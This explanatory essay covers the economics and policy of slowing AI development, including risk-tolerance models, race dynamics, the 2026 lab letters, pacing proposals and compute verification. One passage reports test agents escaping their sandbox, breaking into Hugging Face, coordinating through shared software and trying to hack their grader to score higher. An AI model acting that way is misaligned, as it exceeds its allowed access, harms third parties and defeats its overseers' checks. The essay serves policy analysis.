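When γ is 2, well-being can't exceed 7 units a year. Jones discounts the future by 2% a year, half of which reflects a 1% annual death rate, so an endless future at the maximum is worth 7 ÷ 0.02, or 350. With ordinary growth, well-being approaches the maximum gradually and the total is 325, while with 10% growth it rises faster and the total is 341.7. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7, or 4.9%. Even infinite consumption tomorrow would raise it only to 7.1%.

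If AI also halved the death rate, the discount rate would fall to 1.5%. With growth of 10%, the future would be worth 458, and the highest acceptable risk would rise to 29%.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
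| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer life has such a large effect because a cure for cancer and human extinction both change a person's chance of being alive next year. Someone who is rich gains little from more income but still a great deal from more years of life.

Halving the death rate would raise life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200, which is a lot to expect from any technology. The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, and Jones accepts that many people would consider extinction worse. When he gives more weight to the distant future, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI only makes people richer, but rises above 90% if it also halves the death rate. Few governments would act on that last result, and it is better read as a sign that the welfare function breaks down.

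### How much to spend on reducing the risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) models a society that will build AI anyway and must decide how much to spend on safety. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* explains such figures with an example: if 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to save one life on average.

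At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than the $85,000 the US economy produces per person in a year. Spread over 20 years, that comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year, before adjusting for how well the spending works. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. His calculation counts only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future.

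In Jones's full model, the best amount to spend on reducing AI risk is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. When he ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1%. It was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

These percentages look too high on his assumptions. In his central case, only half of a 1% risk can be removed, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, or 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, the reduction is worth $25,000 a person but costs $85,000. In the March 2025 draft, he appears to count ten years of spending as if it cost one year's income.

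The value-of-life calculation still holds despite this problem. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $8,500 a person, so it would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by 0.085 percentage points, or about a twelfth of a 1% risk. Safety research might well achieve that, but nobody has shown that it would. Jones has since taken leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic. Platypus Economics discloses this and adds that he wrote both papers before the move.

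### Acemoglu and Lensman on learning before adopting

Jones assumes that society knows the risk, whereas in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) society has to learn it. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may have harmful uses that come to light in a "disaster". After a disaster, sectors using the new technology suffer damage, and some can't switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools that could no longer get rid of chatbots after learning that chatbots harm students.

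In their numerical example, the chance that the technology is dangerous starts at 20%. If it is dangerous, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology then can't stop using it. If every sector adopted the technology on the first day, half the economy could be stuck with it.

Waiting helps because every quiet year is mildly good news. By Bayes' rule, the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. Meanwhile, the new technology pulls further ahead of the old one, so waiting costs more. A sector should switch when:

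Extra output this year > chance of being trapped this year × lasting loss if trapped

Sectors where a disaster would do little damage adopt the new technology first, and the most dangerous ones adopt it last. Adoption therefore starts slowly and speeds up. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

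Adopting the better technology more slowly seems odd. In one example, a disaster in a sector in year 40 would do damage worth three times the sector's output. The sector's output with the old technology is 100, and the chance of being trapped that year is about 0.08%.

| | Technology improving 2.6% a year | Technology improving 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Output with the new technology | 127 | 205 |
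| Extra output this year | 27 | 105 |
| Lasting loss if trapped | About 23,000 | About 210,000 |
| Expected loss | 19 | 172 |
| Best choice | Switch | Wait |

The faster-growing technology has a bigger advantage, but the possible loss increases by far more. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so the damage grows with the technology, by 3.8% a year. They discount the future at 4% a year, which barely shrinks a loss growing that fast. Most of the technology's benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of them.

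This result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 6%, under the same formula, this sector switches to the faster technology after about 17 years and to the slower one after about 25, so the paradox disappears. It also disappears if the damage is smaller than what the new technology produces. In that case, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement justifies faster adoption. The case for gradual adoption is more robust, because it requires only learning and a chance of getting stuck with the technology.

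Acemoglu and Lensman's model is about using AI, whereas the 2023 pause letter and the superintelligence statement were about building it. A company can delay selling an AI system to hospitals and still lose control of it in the laboratory. The model also assumes that how much society uses AI doesn't affect how fast it learns about the dangers. But some problems are discovered only through use, and Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that in that case, trying AI in a few sectors first might be better than waiting.

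*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In the paper's model, a regulator doesn't know what a company has learned or how much the company cares about harm to others. The safest rule in the model limits how far the company can scale up in each period but leaves it free to go slower. The regulator adjusts the limit as evidence arrives. This resembles pacing more than a six-month pause, because the limit changes with the evidence instead of ending on a fixed date.

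A pause can also come too early. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that stronger models may make safety research more productive, and that lessons from today's models may not apply to later ones. Researchers might learn little from a pause before those stronger models exist, but pausing later would leave people exposed to the dangers that arise in the meantime.

### Why companies go faster than society would choose

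Acemoglu and Lensman then let companies decide for themselves when to switch. A company counts only the damage it would suffer, so it switches too early. Companies may also switch in the wrong order. For example, AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, which would then be among the first to adopt AI.

Economists call harm that falls on others an externality, and the usual remedy is to tax a company by the part of the expected damage that it ignores. For AI, the tax would have to differ by sector, and setting it would require a lot of information. If sector-specific taxes are impossible, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

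Competition makes the problem worse. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation where everyone may be safer if all AI companies slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses. Suppose two companies share a market worth $100 billion. If only one races, it gets $80 billion and the other gets $20 billion. Each company that races adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost each company $200 billion and everyone else $20 trillion. The table shows expected payoffs in billions of dollars.

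| Choices | Company A | Company B | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Only A races | 78 | 18 | −200 |
| Only B races | 18 | 78 | −200 |
| Both race | 46 | 46 | −400 |

If B slows down, A earns 78 by racing and 50 by slowing. If B races, A earns 46 by racing and 18 by slowing. A earns more by racing either way, and so does B, although both would earn more if neither raced than if both did.

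An agreement between the two companies not to race would fix this, because each would gain $4 billion. But an agreement would not always fix the externality. If racing also brought in enough new customers to earn each company another $10 billion, both would prefer racing to the agreement, and everyone else would still face an expected loss of $400 billion. In the original example, a government could deter both companies by charging $30 billion for racing, more than the $28 billion that either gains from it.

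The companies' choices also depend on how much they think winning is worth. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* (2026) argues that the first company with a fully self-improving model might stay ahead for only a month or two, although it describes a common belief that the lead would be permanent. In this example, if a company that raced alone took only $1 billion from the other, neither would gain by racing. Some of the pressure to race may therefore come from companies overestimating what winning is worth.

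### The case against slowing

The strongest objection to slowing AI down is that people will die waiting for cures. Jones's finding about longer life supports this objection, but his 29% compares adopting AI with never adopting it, whereas a pause only delays the benefits. On the same assumptions, with γ at 2, a one-year delay reduces total welfare by about 0.2% if AI only raises growth, and by about 0.6% if it also halves the death rate. Even in the second case, a one-year pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by roughly 0.6 percentage points. It would be a pure loss if researchers learned nothing useful during the year. *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs*, a post that adds pauses to Jones's model, originally contained a coding error. The corrected version found that some pause was best in certain cases.

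Slowing down could also prolong the danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, whose work Jones discusses, suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but too poor to spend enough on safety. If so, it may be best to grow faster and shorten that period. This is a good argument if growth pays for protection, but not if it comes from AI systems that nobody can control.

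John Cochrane and Noah Smith objected to steering AI because regulators make mistakes too. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles make this objection more precise in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In their model, a tax on expected harm fails because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each of them believes. They propose letting the regulator either allow immediate release or require restricted testing, then approve or withdraw the system based on the test results. The regulator then has to guess less in advance, provided the tests are safe to run.

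Tyler Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI risk to make predictions that investors could act on, on the argument that they should be able to profit from their forecasts if disaster is likely. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replies that people with these worries have mostly advised buying shares such as Nvidia's, because they expect AI to become extremely powerful before it becomes dangerous. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so share prices are a poor guide to that risk.

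Economic models are a better guide to what a slowdown would cost investors. Axios reports that about 40% of the US stock market is tied to AI. Yglesias argues that the resources now going into AI would otherwise be used elsewhere. An electrician who stops wiring data centres can wire houses, but that won't compensate someone whose pension is invested in chipmakers.

A harder problem is that rivals may keep going. Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI spending six more months on safety tests while Anthropic and Google continue at full speed. A national law would remove the disadvantage against other American companies but not against China. As with a ban on superintelligence, this objection is much weaker if China slows down too, but each side would need a way to verify that the other had slowed down.

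### Why an economist who expects little from AI can sign a prohibition

Acemoglu signed FLI's call to prohibit superintelligence, and his low forecast of AI's economic benefits makes signing easier. He expects AI to add only about 1.5% to GDP over ten years, or about 0.15% a year. By Jones's rule, the highest acceptable yearly risk of extinction would then be 0.15% ÷ 6, or one in 4,000. Someone who expected growth of 10% a year could accept a risk more than 60 times as high. Acemoglu would also lose little from the prohibition, as Zvi said of sceptics in general, because it would still allow the kind of AI on which he based his forecast.

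But Jones observes that AI seems most likely to threaten people in the same futures in which it makes them much richer. Someone who doubts that AI will be powerful enough to transform the economy should usually also doubt that it will be powerful enough to cause extinction. Acemoglu's position makes more sense if he has other harms in mind, such as disinformation and the displacement of workers, because AI can do great damage in these ways without adding much to GDP.

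### Martin Wolf's argument for slowing

In September 2026, Martin Wolf, the chief economics commentator of the Financial Times, supported slowing AI down without relying on any estimate of the risk. In a column also published in The Irish Times as *'I told you so' will be too late*, he argued that slowing is rational when risks are "unknown, perhaps huge, and also hard to contain". He thought swarms of rogue AI agents taking over large parts of the internet would be bad enough to justify a slowdown, even for people who do not fear extinction.

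Wolf took seriously the suspicion that AI companies want a slowdown for their own benefit, whether to save money on an expensive race, form a "cosy cartel" with friendly regulators, or head off stricter rules. He answered that governments rightly regulate banks, drug makers and nuclear power, which can also do huge damage. This comparison rebuts the claim that regulation is illegitimate, but it doesn't resolve the worry about cartels, since banking and nuclear power are hard for new companies to enter. A rule that limited only the largest training runs would protect incumbents less than one that required every AI company to buy a licence.

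He saw competition between companies and between countries as the two main obstacles, which also appear in the economists' models. He cited former US Treasury secretaries Hank Paulson and Robert Rubin, who wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to work towards an AI treaty. They also proposed a presidential working group where rival companies could discuss safety without breaking competition law.

Wolf guessed that "nothing much" would happen for now, and described three possible results. The fears might prove exaggerated. A disaster that people survive might lead to strict rules, as thalidomide did for medicines in Britain in the 1960s. Or the first real disaster might be too large to recover from. His case for acting early depends on the third possibility, and it is weaker for systems that people can switch off and withdraw. It also does not show how much to slow down, which a government would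 need to know to weigh the lives a delay might save against the deaths it might cause.

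## Letters from inside the AI companies, July to November 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model, similar in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol, that was running with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents started messaging one another in May through Artifactory, a program for storing shared software. In early July they compromised Artifactory and caused an outage, then escaped through a separate, previously unknown flaw in it. Axios reports that they were trying to score higher on the evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI named its own models five days later (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). In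 August OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. It had also missed several warning signs (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the weeks when the behaviour developed (Fortune, 2026).

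### Pacing the Frontier

A week after OpenAI's admission, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up progress. Their one request of the US government, quoted by The Next Web, was to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

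The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight, in a passage that the software developer Manton Reece (2026) copied to his blog. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Someone who sees only a 10% chance that a slowdown will ever be necessary can still want the option, because the tools for it may take years to build and the need could arise within months.

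The companies also lack a way to slow down together. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", according to the newsletter Subtle Reality Shift. A company that could verify what its rivals were doing would have less reason to keep racing. Gao wants an actual slowdown, beyond the option of one. He compared the coming "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds ever better AI, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and wrote that people must coordinate to slow it down. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post by a supporter of the letter, also asks for an actual slowdown. It argues that the leading companies are under pressure to rush because they have to justify their valuations and pay off their debts.

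The request does not specify who would decide when to use the tools. FLI's 2023 letter, by contrast, proposed a start date for its pause but left the end open. Leaving the trigger out of the request probably attracted signatories, because Gao and someone who expects never to need a slowdown would disagree about when to begin one.

Who signed matters more than the number of signatures, which passed 1,300 within days. Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also lists Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left the company.

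Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter. He called it the most important open letter in years, partly because he had not expected one like it to win so much support. The two companies had sounded further apart in June, when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted to help build the systems for a credible slowdown or pause, while OpenAI argued that no single company or interest group should decide the pace of AI. The letter suited both positions because it left the task of pacing AI to governments. After the break-in, Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to strengthen its defences.

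The endorsements of *Pacing the Frontier* are a smaller concession than they appear. Altman and Amodei had both signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter or the superintelligence statement. Like the extinction statement, *Pacing the Frontier* did not oblige either company to delay a model.

### The letter defending open-weight models

Three days before *Pacing the Frontier*, Nvidia and other companies published a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Subtle Reality Shift counts 50 signatories, mostly companies that supply AI infrastructure or platforms, and summarises the letter as a call for AI to advance faster and spread as widely as possible. According to Willison, the signatories appealed to a tradition of learning from and improving on existing technology, which they traced to the open-source software movement. Nvidia also has a commercial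 reason to support open release, since everyone who runs a downloaded model needs chips.

The Next Web observed that the labs whose staff signed *Pacing the Frontier* had championed openness only days earlier. Anthropic was an exception. It did not sign the open-weights letter, and three days later it published a reply in which Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the US and that people could use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He also called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", which copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But Anthropic said in the reply that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

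Pacing conflicts with open release because pacing depends on being able to hold a model back. If a company finds that a model helps people write computer viruses, it can switch off the copies on its own servers, but it can't delete the copies other people have downloaded or stop those people from removing the safeguards. A rule that made the company wait before using the model to build a successor would also achieve little if anyone else could download the model and start immediately.

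Open-weight developers could also overtake the leading companies if those companies slow down. Suppose the best open-weight models are nine months behind. If the leaders work at half speed for 18 months, they make nine months' worth of progress, while open-weight developers working at full speed make 18 months' worth and catch up. In practice, open-weight developers would probably slow down somewhat too, because some of them learn from the leaders' models. That helps explain why Amodei pairs pacing with a crackdown on distillation.

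One advantage of open release over pacing is that it spreads control of AI among many people. According to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Altman said in September that AI could go catastrophically wrong in two ways: extraordinary power could be concentrated in too few hands, or people could lose control of the future to AI. Someone who takes both dangers seriously could favour pacing for models at the frontier and open release for those well behind it. That compromise works until an open-weight model becomes good enough at AI research to start the process that worries the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*.

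### Amodei's case for slowing down

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter he had signed, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying how to align them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do both, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

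He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. METR later supported part of this claim when it found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

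His second reason was the Hugging Face break-in. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast is much less certain than the facts of the break-in, because defenders will have better AI by then too.

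Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law prevents such agreements. Third, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of such agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

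The newspaper also identifies a tension in Amodei's plan, which is for American companies to slow down and still pull further ahead of China, helped by chip restrictions, a crackdown on distillation and tighter security. The article tests this against a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. In the case most like Amodei's, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. The model implies that the follower stops when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and that cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. Yet Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

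That criticism is fair about persuading China, but chip controls could still gain time if China never agrees. They also make diplomacy with China harder. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the essay an attempt to hold back China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

Amodei's American rivals were friendlier, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all backed the essay within days. Altman added that "pacing" did not mean "stopping", and that companies need not wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law before giving the public more assurance. He said OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a training run will be safe, before any major reinforcement-learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Older company policies focused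 on finished models and would have done little about agents that escaped during testing.

Clark and Pachocki also wrote a paper on an intelligence explosion that month with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. Hinton and Bengio had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence a year earlier, while Clark and Pachocki work for companies that are trying to build extremely powerful AI. The collaboration shows that people can take the same danger seriously and still disagree about what to do.

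### Five elements for a law

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a second part of the essay, with principles for legislation that would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, sets out the five principles most clearly.

| Element | What the law would require |
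|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks when they start training a frontier model, when they start using it internally and when they release it, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and audits | A government agency or an approved third party tests models and audits companies, and the authorities can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators get access close to an employee's |
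| Waiting period | Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and an agency can extend the wait |
| Safety standards | Models that reach a given level of ability meet matching safety and security standards, or the authorities can stop their training or deployment |

The waiting period is the most unusual part. A 60-day wait between generations would limit a company to about six rounds of self-improvement a year, however good its AI became at research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would allow about 26 rounds. The shorter wait gives people some time to study a new model, but it would do little to slow AI that could design a successor in a week.

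Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they have followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They both also think liability alone is not enough.

These rules are much tougher than anything in *Pacing the Frontier*, but, like the licensing system Tegmark described, they could allow a superintelligence that most of the public opposed. Amodei still considers a pause or a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He argues that authoritarian states might get there first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. Representative Greg Casar replied that "laws are better" than blog posts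 and promoted the ban he and Bernie Sanders have proposed.

### Altman and Brockman's limits on superintelligence

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay on the same day, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's launch. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its own future, and that every frontier company should be willing to promise the same. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their two principles. The first is that companies should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The second is that a company should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

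The first principle addresses a problem that better alignment might not solve. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. For example, if a government asked such a system to run its power grid, and the system redesigned the grid in a way no engineer could follow, officials could accept or reject the design but not judge it. They might soon accept everything it proposed, even though the system had never disobeyed them.

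OpenAI suggests basing the limits mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/4 in one place and 1/16 in another, its perplexity over the two is 8, as if it had chosen among eight equally likely words each time. A lower score means better predictions, and OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". The measure takes little computation and changes smoothly from one model to the next, so a company could tell when it was approaching a limit.

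Perplexity is less suitable for measuring how far AI exceeds people. Redwood Research found in 2022 that even small language models predicted the next piece of text better than people did, so on this measure AI passed human level years ago without becoming superintelligent. According to Zvi, OpenAI's published scores are for its base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet had the further training that companies give their models. That training could therefore make a model much better at hacking without changing its published score. Perplexity also depends on the test text a company chooses, so rivals would have to agree on the same hidden sample to compare their scores.

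The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Researchers read the reasoning that models write out while solving problems. Brockman has warned that reading it may become less useful as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Monitoring is a sensible place to start because companies could lose it well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

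Altman and Brockman did not propose an inspector, a penalty or a number for the first limit. They wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but did not explain how society would decide. Amodei's essay is more useful to a legislator because it proposes specific powers for agencies and a specific waiting time for companies. Altman and Brockman go further on principle because they accept that some AI might be too capable to build even if it works as intended.

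### Are the companies trying to form a cartel?

A cartel is a group of companies that agree to restrict competition so they all earn more. The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei does want rivals to agree on limits and says some of this coordination would need government support to be lawful. The leading companies could save a lot of money if they all trained fewer models. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier, and economists generally expect collusion to be easier in a small group than in a large one.

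But their behaviour that autumn doesn't look like a cartel's. ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace. Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Cartel members would normally hold back releases. They would also be unlikely to invite outside evaluators to sit beside their staff and report incidents, since the evaluators might notice the collusion.

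Higher profits would not prove bad faith either, because an agreement not to race can benefit both the companies and the public. Altman's answer that companies can start without an exemption from competition law is helpful because it separates most safety work from the agreements that need watching. Two companies can each let in evaluators without discussing prices or release dates. If they want to agree on when to train their next models, a government could approve that specific agreement without otherwise changing competition law.

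### Would the rules protect them?

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Donald Trump asked on Truth Social when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. On that theory, a company asks for rules that it can afford to follow and its smaller competitors can't.

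Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, made this accusation against Amodei's second essay. He argued that rules for companies with "armies of lawyers" would let the incumbents write the rules and shut everyone else out. But a framework that Anthropic published in June exempts most newcomers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework covers only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $300 million research budget would be exempt even if its model exceeded the computing threshold. The rules would apply only once the start-up had grown into a serious competitor, when it could probably afford the lawyers it needed.

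Le Pogam's other objection is harder to answer. He complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but said nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* shares this concern and argues that a government should have to defend any shutdown before a judge. Cato favours a clear threshold for intervention and cites one from a draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in lost or damaged property. Such a threshold would restrain a vindictive official, but it would also rule out intervention after most accidents. By Amodei's own account, the damage at Hugging Face was far below that threshold.

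Companies could also be asking for mild rules to avoid harsh ones. That would explain why they became interested in pacing just as Sanders and Casar were planning a permanent ban. In September the heads of the leading companies signed an accord with Trump that relied mainly on voluntary measures. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that it remains unclear how much oversight they would accept.

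The best evidence against this reading is Amodei's position on state laws and lawsuits. A company that wanted protection would ask Congress to override state laws and to shield anyone who followed the federal rules from lawsuits. He has asked for neither, and he publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to block state regulation. There is less evidence about OpenAI. Altman has said he welcomes consistent federal requirements, which could mean either a strong minimum or one weak rule for the whole country. Legislators could find out by asking him whether states should be free to go further.

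### Is it publicity?

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The company was also preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A warning that AI could take over the internet makes the product sound powerful. Critics had made the same point about the extinction statement in 2023.

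Anthropic's actions give this reading some support. Along with the second essay, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, objects that outsiders never saw the original date and can't confirm the new one. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in the document it filed for its share sale. It had also released new models ten days after the first essay and again ten days before its shares began trading.

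The same filing is also evidence against the suspicion. Lying to investors in such a document risks legal action, so even the blog's author believes Anthropic moved something. Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to its business, warning that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up almost half of it.

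OpenAI gives a similar answer. It says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", though outsiders can't measure how far the pause set it back. The pause followed embarrassing failures of its own systems, which a company is unlikely to choose as advertising. Publicity is also an unlikely motive for the 267 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* anonymously at launch, though some may own shares in their companies.

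Mowshowitz thinks Amodei's strategy may do harm even though Amodei is sincere. Amodei calls it a "race to the top", in which Anthropic competes at the frontier to show that responsible practices are possible and to make rivals copy them. He says he asks job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they rejected, and that those companies often become interested in the same practice. Mowshowitz likes that effect but argues that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence. He thinks Anthropic could set the same example while in second place.

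Karpf's main conclusion does not depend on Amodei's motives. He agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and infers that the people who face those incentives should not set the pace. The companies partly accept this by asking for laws and outside evaluators. Until a law exists, though, Anthropic decides for itself when its security is good enough to resume training. It has said it will extend the delay in January if it is not satisfied. A longer delay while Google keeps releasing new models would be hard to explain as publicity.

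## How a ban or a slowdown could be verified and enforced

A company or country that slows down needs to know whether its rivals have slowed down too. Anthropic's competitors, for example, have only its word that it delayed its next model. Outsiders could check such claims by measuring computation, tracking chips, inspecting data centres, placing examiners inside companies or comparing how well models predict text. Each method misses something, so a serious agreement would probably need several.

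### Counting the computation in a training run

A compute threshold is a legal trigger set by the number of calculations that go into training a model. Anyone who knows the model's size and how much text it learned from can estimate that number:

Training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words and fragments of words it is trained on. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues, who drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimate 3 × 10²⁴, which is three times the limit they propose for new models.

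An inspector who distrusts a developer's figures can check them against the number of chips used and how long they ran. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do almost 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and perhaps half that in practice. At that rate, sixteen H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations, where the treaty's monitoring begins, and two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴. If a company declares a run of 10²³ operations but its chips were busy long enough to do 10²⁴, it would need to explain the difference.

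Both estimates fail if the company hides some of its chips. They also don't account for distillation, which can give a small model much of a larger one's ability for a fraction of the computation.

### Why training computation is a weakening signal

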